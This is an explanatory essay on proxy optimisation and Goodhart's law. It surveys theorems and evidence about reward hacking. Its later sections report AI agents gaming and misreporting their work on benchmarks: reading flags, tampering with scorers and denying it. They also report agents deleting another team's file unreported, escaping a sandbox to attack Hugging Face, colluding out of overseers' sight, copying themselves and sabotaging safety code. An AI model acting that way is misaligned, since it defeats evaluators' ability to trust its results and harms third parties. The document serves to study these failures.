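Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
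|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare capacity, so revenue and engagement improve without lowering diversity or well-being. It then reduces diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement further. This increases true utility until all four attributes reach 5, and decreases it afterwards. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86, but an agent that maximises only the proxy still takes it. Researchers have also measured this pattern of gains followed by harm in language models.

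Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. Neth quotes Stuart Russell making the same point about variables that an objective ignores: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

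Driving an attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous, so they also prove a theorem about how far true utility can fall. It assumes a condition they call compactness, which roughly means that changing the world in any one direction for long enough leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources. When the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

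### Neth's criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that optimising a proxy is often harmful but argues that compactness does not explain why. He uses a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best world has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. It ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, total utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, total utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to distinguish the loss from the gain.

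Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can be. In the same example, Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of worlds doesn't change, and the agent still sacrifices beauty for happiness, but compactness no longer holds. Many philosophers prefer bounded utility functions, because unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

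Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's world. Under this condition, an agent that fully optimises the proxy leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. In his example, the condition holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature and fails when it starts with 2. It requires only a ranking of worlds, not a measure of how much better one is than another. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible worlds keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If only Minimal Balance holds, the agent misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

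Actual Balance is easy to accept in the thermostat case. The designers' count leaves out how many people have good lives. That number is well above zero today, and most of us would consider any world where it is zero worse than this one. Neth also notes that the theorem about omitted features requires the proxy to increase with whatever it measures but does not require those things to be good, so it covers a proxy that counts something worthless.

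He acknowledges that the results describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon the harm begins. He also acknowledges that they cover only proxies that omit something, and not proxies that include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights.

### Rewarding a step on the way

An objective can also go wrong by slightly rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that can work towards a final goal or stay at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful on the way. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn another. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20.

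Suppose the main reward, M, is 100 and the agent can reach the final goal once every 1,000 steps. Pursuing that goal earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step under the proxy, so the agent stays there and never reaches the final goal. The mistaken reward is a twentieth of the main one, but the agent collects it at every step. With these numbers, the designers would have to keep the mistaken reward below 0.1, a thousandth of the main one.

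### Errors with heavy tails

Carlsmith's version of the argument assumes that the highest-scoring outcome is, by the true standard, like a random one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen, and that it depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. They write the proxy as

U = V + X

where V is true utility and X is the error.

A quantity has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have ten billion dollars between them, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. When the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case, as the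 minimum score for accepting an outcome rises, the average true utility of the accepted outcomes ends up no higher than if they were chosen at random.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. Suppose the true utility V and the error X are independent and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Among outcomes that score 20, the average true utility is 10. The other half of the score is error, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Raising the score still raises true utility.

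Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The language model maximises

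E[U] − βD

Here E[U] is its average score, D (the KL divergence) measures how far its behaviour has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t², so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. If training makes such answers appear once in every 100,000, the average score rises by more than 10, but D is only about 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can rise without limit in this way while D shrinks towards zero. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

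Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models to see which case applied, using the scores of 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one set was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the failure. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of quality. They note that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them.

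### Objectives that pass a test

Developers test a system before deploying it and reject it if its objective disagrees too much with what people want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a disastrous objective could pass such a test.

They begin with a general definition of an optimiser. It takes three inputs: an amount of optimisation power k, a value function g that it pursues, and a starting probability for each state of the world. It returns new probabilities that satisfy four rules:

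1. With no power, the probabilities stay the same.
2. As power increases, the average of g never falls.
3. As power increases without limit, the world almost certainly ends up in a state close to the highest value of g.
4. The average of g approaches that highest value.

One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state x by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

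new probability of x = p(x)eᵏᵍ⁽ˣ⁾ / Σ p(y)eᵏᵍ⁽ʸ⁾

Let f be the human value function and g the objective an agent pursues. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power brings the average of f down to its worst possible level, whichever optimiser the agent uses and wherever it starts.

In their railway example, an agent controls two switches at a junction, with one train approaching each. People want both trains to go straight. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash. The agent agrees with people about three of the four states.

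| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose all four states are equally likely at the start. The Boltzmann formula then gives these results:

| Power | Chance of a crash | Average human value | Average human value with a correct objective |
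|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

At power 1 the wrong objective hardly matters, because the agent barely changes the odds, but at power 50 it causes a crash almost every time. An agent with the correct objective becomes more useful as its power grows, so observers who saw only weak versions of the two agents could easily underestimate how much the objective matters.

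Cross and colleagues prove that in any world with finitely many states, if people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass a test that allows even one wrong state, because the agent can give the worst state a perfect score. If people regard some states as perfect, the agent has to be wrong about all of those as well as the worst one for its objective to be catastrophic, so the test can be less strict. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million configurations. If none of them is perfect, the developers would have to check them all to exclude every catastrophic objective.

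Cross and colleagues describe a test that allows an objective to differ from human values by more than a set tolerance in only a small share of cases. When the world varies continuously, some catastrophic objective will pass this test, however small the tolerance and the share. Such an objective follows human values closely almost everywhere but has a narrow spike in value at the worst state. If the spike covers a millionth of the possible states, 1,000 random checks will miss it 99.9% of the time.

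A different result deals with Neth's wrongly weighted proxies, where the agent values everything that people value but trades some things off at different rates. How much value people lose depends on how resources limit the options. Suppose people's value function is 2a + b and the agent's is a + 2b. If resources limit a + b to 10, people would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses 10 of b, worth 10 to them, so they lose half the value. If resources instead limit a² + b² to 100, the best outcome for people is worth 22.4 and the agent's choice is worth 17.9, so they lose about a fifth.

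Cross and colleagues prove that the worst case depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one good thing without reducing another. An agent that values all the right things always ends up on this frontier. No set of trade-offs leads to disaster if every state there is fairly good for people, but if any state there is terrible, some set of trade-offs leads the agent to it. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but may still serve as many bad meals as it can.

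These theorems prove that bad objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the objective with the spike as unnatural and expecting most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible objective. Training seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Simplicity would not guarantee safety either. "Maximise the number of satisfied goals" is a very short description with no spike, but it ranks a whole class of worlds wrongly, and a test that covered only worlds like ours would not detect the error.

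Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of taking the best.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe. They set a safety threshold between the results of two ignorant agents, one that acts at random and achieves little, and another that competently pursues an arbitrary objective and wrecks the world. They call any result below this threshold catastrophic.

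Their theorem applies to a very capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. If its results are to stay above the threshold on average, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

I ≥ (1/p) × D

D depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If V is the safety threshold and q is roughly what an agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary objective, then

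D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

The other factor, 1/p, depends on whether the agent can achieve that outcome. Each outcome has a chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is small, the designer cannot describe only one safe outcome, because the agent probably cannot achieve it, so the objective has to identify a long list of alternatives.

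If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be far larger. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and software logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

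The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who learns that people dislike one train crash can infer that they dislike others. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups that are independent of each other and gives every outcome in a group the same value. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group.

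Their argument that p could remain tiny depends on assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is doubtful for broad groups. "People go on living much as they do now" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them, even if only by doing very little. Then p is close to 1, and the designer needs only enough information to pick out a safe group. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against objectives that cannot generalise, but a much weaker one against a system that has learned broad human concepts.

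Marklund and colleagues also have a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that improves its proxy score but is penalised for moving away from an uninformed policy, one that uses no knowledge of the world or of what people want. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, optimised to some moderate level, does better than the uninformed policy, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. Like the theorems of Cross and colleagues, this is an existence proof, and it gives no method for choosing the proxy or deciding when to stop optimising.

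### Other people's values

Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people, since nothing in its general form is specific to machines. If any departure from the true utility function is fatal under enough optimisation, then other people's values are fatal too, because no two people value exactly the same things. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value, which makes them paperclip maximisers relative to him.

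Such differences can be hard to notice in ordinary life. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city and then separate towards opposite ends of the region. Classical utilitarians have much in common with negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure would want different kinds of hedonium.

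Carlsmith argues that someone who accepted this reasoning would trust only their present self with the future. They could not trust other people, or even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

Most people won't accept that conclusion, so they have to reject part of the argument. They could say that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith replies that this is a convenient empirical claim nobody has yet defended. He thinks many people with unlimited power would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, not every small difference in values would lead to a future with almost no value.

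He also suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent that can rearrange everything. People have always had different utility functions, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others stop anyone from imposing their own. One reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that population growth constantly brings in people with different values, which doesn't seem to make the rest of us worse off. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power offers little comfort if none of the powerful agents cares about people. If a staple maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser shared the world, humans might still die even though neither agent was a dictator.

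His challenge refutes the claim that every error is fatal, but some errors still could be. A hedonist and a lover of variety want different futures, yet both would regard a world in which nobody feels anything as a catastrophe. The hedonist's universe at least contains beings whose experiences are good. The thermostat maximiser's objective is much further from either of their objectives than those two are from each other.

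### When small errors stay small

One guarantee holds however powerful the agent is. Suppose its value function g never differs from the true function f by more than ε, for any outcome it could bring about. Let x be the best outcome by the true function and y the best by the agent's. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible one. In the railway example, an agent whose values were all within 0.05 of the human ones could choose a state at most 0.1 worse than the best. It would always send both trains straight, because the next best state is 0.2 worse. The agent that causes a crash misvalues one state by 1.0, so it is slightly wrong only in the sense that it misvalues few states.

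This guarantee is hard to get for an objective that adds things up, because every copy of an item repeats the error in its weight. In the earlier resource example, a weight of 1% for each thermostat was enough to leave no people. To keep the total error small, the designers need either a very accurate weight for each kind of thing the agent could make in large numbers, or a limit on how much each kind can add to the total.

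*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others showing that, when errors have no fixed limit, the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true goal's. If the goal has the heavier tail, so that extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero at high scores, and further optimisation achieves nothing. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

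Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a system's objective can differ from what people want in so many ways. They also say that nobody can measure the relevant tails, since nobody can write down the true goal. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not make heavy tails likely.

Errors can also stay small if people correct them in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a series of incomplete proxies can steadily improve the world. At each stage a person chooses the attributes that currently matter most, and the agent optimises those until the person updates the list. This works if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person updates the list. Neth objects that the person would need to know how much every attribute matters in every state, and someone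 who knew that would hardly need a proxy.

He prefers the more modest rule of letting the agent optimise the best available proxy and stopping it when things start getting worse. The rule requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, and he finds it plausible for public policy. An AI system would also have to let people switch it off, which a maximiser has reason to resist.

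## Whether trained AI systems pursue crude proxies

Premise 6 of the thermostat argument is that AI systems may come to pursue crude objectives hard enough for this to matter. Theorems about proxies do not settle the premise, because they assume an agent that already has an objective and do not describe what training produces. Evidence from trained systems supports part of the premise. These systems often exploit flaws in the measures used to score them, and a few have taken elaborate steps to do so. No experiment has found a system that tries to make the whole world fit one simple objective, though some researchers expect more capable systems to do so.

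### Images that fool a classifier

Yudkowsky's tiny smiling faces have a real counterpart. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune took networks that could recognise objects in photographs and searched for the images that would score highest in each category. In one method, which imitated evolution, a program altered images at random, kept the ones the network rated highest, and repeated this for thousands of generations. The results look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but the network labelled many of them as lions, penguins or baseballs with more than 99% confidence.

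The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. The search had kept the features that the network used to tell categories apart and left out the rest of the object. Many images also repeated one feature, which is tiling on a very small scale. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

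They also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. With handwritten digits, a fresh search kept finding new images that fooled the retrained network. The fix worked better with photographs, where the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%.

Later work showed that the outcome depends heavily on the classifier. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on images altered to mislead it, then adjusted other images to raise its score for a chosen category. This time the results looked like dogs or birds to people too. A network trained this way is a much better proxy, although a determined attacker can still fool it.

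These classifiers had no goals, and the researchers supplied the search. The results are therefore evidence about what a maximiser might do with a trained classifier, but not about whether training produces maximisers.

### Gains followed by losses

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured a similar problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large reward model.

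The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured as an improvement on the original model, closely follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The formula then gives these results:

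| Answers to choose from | Improvement in true score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 0 |

The proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more ratings, did better. The decline was gradual, unlike the near-certain crash at the railway junction. But these models only wrote text, and choosing among a few thousand answers is weak optimisation.

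Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) greatly reduced the losses by training several proxies and relying on the most pessimistic one. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that using several proxies helped but did not eliminate the problem, because the proxies tended to share errors.

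### Cheating by recent models

The most capable models now work as agents that write code, run commands and browse the web over many steps. They can find a flaw in a scoring system on their own. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. On a task that rewarded fast code, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. On a broader set of tasks the rate was below 1%, perhaps because the model usually could not see how the scoring worked.

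*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models legitimately solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the flag from the files that ran the test. All but one of the models cheated. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from a test of this kind.

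Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for answers. A stricter version listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. The instructions increased cheating in four models. The models' cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

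Some critics argue that models often misbehave because they are unsure what people want. In an experiment with a simulated stock trader, strongly worded instructions for or against insider trading moved the rate of misconduct to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. A system that cared only about its score should respond less to users' wishes. The large fall in cheating in Kouremetis's study could come from either kind of system, because the strictest prompt also threatened automatic failure, which would deter a system that cared only about its score.

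The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers a broader comparison. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, tasked with freeing space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

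| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. Some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least, so greater ability does not inevitably bring more cheating, and developers can apparently train much of it away. A low rate could also mean that a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would elsewhere.

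In July 2026 OpenAI agents were attempting ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, inside a sandbox meant to keep them offline. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal adds that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

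This is a real example of instrumental convergence. The agents sought access to another company's computers because it would help them with a test score. But the score was for a single benchmark, and nothing in the incident suggests that the agents wanted high scores in general or would have kept gathering computers once they had the answers. A thermostat maximiser, by contrast, would never finish its task, because there would always be more matter to convert.

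Most reported misbehaviour by agents is much less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' complaints from public posts. A language model classified 217 (6%) of the 3,607 incidents as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness. About 79% of all incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about unusual failures, but the figures fit Marklund and colleagues' observation that most recorded reward hacking has been harmless.

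Counts of this kind probably miss many cases, because cheating can be hard to spot. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 169 records of agents doing AI research. The typical record has over a million characters, and the average record has 264 commands, usually only one of which is cheating. Models had to find the cheating commands without flagging legitimate ones. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines both requirements. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

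### Giving a model a set point

Another way to test the thermostat argument is to give a model a goal with a natural stopping point and see whether it stops. Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose did this in the BioBlue study (2025). In one task, a language model had to keep a quantity near a target level over many steps, as a thermostat does. In other tasks, the model had to balance several such quantities or harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it.

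The models seemed to understand the tasks and did well at first. In some runs they did well until the end. In others, a model started to increase the quantity without limit, or pursued one goal and neglected the rest, and it seldom recovered. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that language models appear to have several limited goals but are still biased towards maximising a single one.

A less worrying explanation is that language models learn to continue text, so after a few steps of rising consumption a model may simply continue the pattern in its own record, without any underlying desire for more. This does not easily explain why the failures so often resembled maximising rather than some other pattern. Whatever the explanation, a target level in the instructions did not reliably keep the models near it.

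Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, also suggest that earlier text strongly influences behaviour. *Technical Report* (2025) gave simulated stock traders the goal of maximising profit or of minimising emissions, then pressured them to pursue the other goal. All of them drifted to some extent. Drift occurred in both directions, so the agents were not just reverting to a favourite goal. Stronger instructions at the start made them much more resistant to drift.

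*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist this pressure better but remain susceptible when the record they continue from already contains drift. In another experiment, models that had started a task with a profit goal received a new environmental goal partway through. GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched to the new goal immediately, while other families varied. Hardly any model followed a mixture of the two goals.

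These agents can pursue a single goal consistently, but the goal comes from their instructions. New instructions can often replace it, whereas a paperclip maximiser would resist such a change.

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for instrumental convergence in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They report cases in which a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself without being asked. Copying itself could help a model earn more. But language models are also trained on many stories about AIs that copy themselves, so we cannot tell from a few such cases whether the behaviour came from the goal or from the stories.

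### Whether reward becomes the goal

The agent in the thermostat case wants a high count. Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained to get a high reward need not want reward in the same way. When an action brings reward during training, the training algorithm adjusts the network to strengthen whatever processes led to the action. This can happen without the network representing reward at all, and a network that does represent reward need not want it.

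A person's goals can differ from what they would find rewarding. Someone who has never taken heroin may believe that it would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason, because their present goals include staying healthy and keeping their job.

On Turner's view, a system rewarded in training for the number of goals it satisfied would acquire whatever habits and concerns had worked well there, such as curing diseases and growing food. If it had never earned reward by making thermostats, it might have no inclination to start. The system would not automatically adopt the objective its designers wrote down.

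This removes the simplest route to a thermostat maximiser, but a system that does not pursue reward could still pursue something crude. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Training had rewarded the agents for getting the coin, but they had learned to go right. This is a clear case of a trained system following a proxy that nobody specified, though only in a single game.

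Maier and colleagues make a more general argument. They use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, and they argue that it is almost certainly false in practice. The gap between a trained model's performance and the best possible performance is the sum of three errors:

gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

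Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings for the network. Estimation error arises because the training data are a limited sample of the world. Approximation error arises because a network of finite size cannot represent every function. None of these can be negative, so the gap is zero only if all three errors are zero.

Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most important of the three errors because it changes what the model learns. If nearly all the insects in the training photographs are on leaves, a network may learn to treat leaves as a sign of an insect, and then fail when an insect appears somewhere else. So even a perfectly written objective would not guarantee a system that follows it. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. But the insect example describes a classification mistake rather than a goal, and the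 three errors do not imply that any goals a system learns will be simple.

Some researchers think capable systems might come to pursue reward after all. Suppose an agent chooses among plans by predicting how much reward each will bring. If its predictions are accurate, it will rate a plan to take control of the reward signal very highly. If it rejects that plan because its predictions are inaccurate, it is pursuing something other than reward. That could be good if the difference is one the designers would want.

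Experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give each side some support. In November 2025 its researchers reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated ways, and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, so reward alone did not determine what the model learned, which is what Turner would expect. The results also show that learning to cheat on one kind of task can lead to wider misbehaviour. InternetUA reports that in further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment.

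### Whether understanding human values is enough

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about specifying the right objective. In 2023 he argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people. If so, developers have something close to a working description of human values without having written it by hand. He limited his argument to specifying the goal and did not claim that an AI would adopt it.

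This is a strong objection to the thermostat story as it stands. The designers could score plans by a language model's judgement instead of by a count, and the thermostat plan would get a very low score.

Critics reply that knowing what people value and acting on it are different things. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests this by asking language models to choose between an option that serves an operational goal but causes harm and one that avoids the harm. The models first rated the options for harm, and all of them judged the goal-serving option more harmful, broadly in line with people's ratings. Yet many of them still chose that option when they had a goal to meet.

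This supports the critics but does not refute Barnett, whose claim is about the quality of the judgement. Developers could use sound judgements as a training signal to make models act on them more often. The low rates of cheating among some recent models suggest that some kind of training can greatly reduce it.

A harder problem is whether the judgement would stay sound when an agent searches widely for plans that satisfy it. The networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested were good at classifying photographs, but a search still found images of static that they classified as a lion. A language model that judges ordinary plans well might likewise approve a very strange plan if an agent had searched billions of possibilities for one it would approve. Barnett's argument is therefore most reassuring when the agent considers fairly ordinary plans, and less so when it can search as widely as the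 maximiser in the thermostat case.

### Whether more capable systems will have simpler goals

Current models have absorbed a wide range of human concerns. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, for instance, rank many different outcomes, and nothing about their consistency makes them simple. In 2024 the researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that this might change. He was trying to give a clear version of Yudkowsky's case for squiggle maximisers, in which the goal emerges from training, and he did not say that he endorsed it. It has three steps:

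1. As AI systems become more intelligent, they represent the world in more compressed forms.
2. The simplest goals to represent resemble the goal of making as many squiggles as possible.
3. If the compression continues and applies to goals, then the goals of very intelligent systems will move towards squiggle maximisation.

The first step relies on the common view that intelligence is the ability to find patterns. For example, a system that recognises a cat in a photograph can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and a law of physics summarises a vast number of observations.

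For the second step, Ngo argues that a goal is simpler if an agent can score small parts of the world separately and add up the results, ignoring how the parts affect one another. An agent can check a tiny volume of space for a molecular squiggle, but it can't measure freedom or justice this way. A goal is also simpler if it applies everywhere, because a goal of making squiggles in one room must also define the room. A simple goal of this kind is a sum over everything that exists, and endless copying is the best strategy for such a goal.

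Ngo sees a human parallel in hedonistic utilitarianism, since some of its supporters favour hedonium. Readers pointed out that few philosophers hold this view. Ngo replied that most of those who do are not completely committed to it, but he still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

Several readers rejected the inference from compressed knowledge to simple goals. One argued that a dog is more intelligent than a single-celled organism and has more complex goals, and that a person's goals are more complex still. A more intelligent mind may represent any one thing more compactly, but it also represents many more things, including things it can want. Another reader objected that good compression preserves what matters, so a system that lost most of its goal through compression would have become worse at pursuing it.

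Others argued that a goal should survive a change in how an agent understands the world. If an agent wants people to be healthy and then comes to understand biology much better, it can restate the same goal in the new terms. Ngo answered that goals and beliefs may not be clearly separable. In people, wanting something often looks like a deep conviction that it would be good, so pressure to simplify beliefs could simplify goals too. He added that the orthogonality thesis does not rule this out, because it is about which minds are possible, not which are likely.

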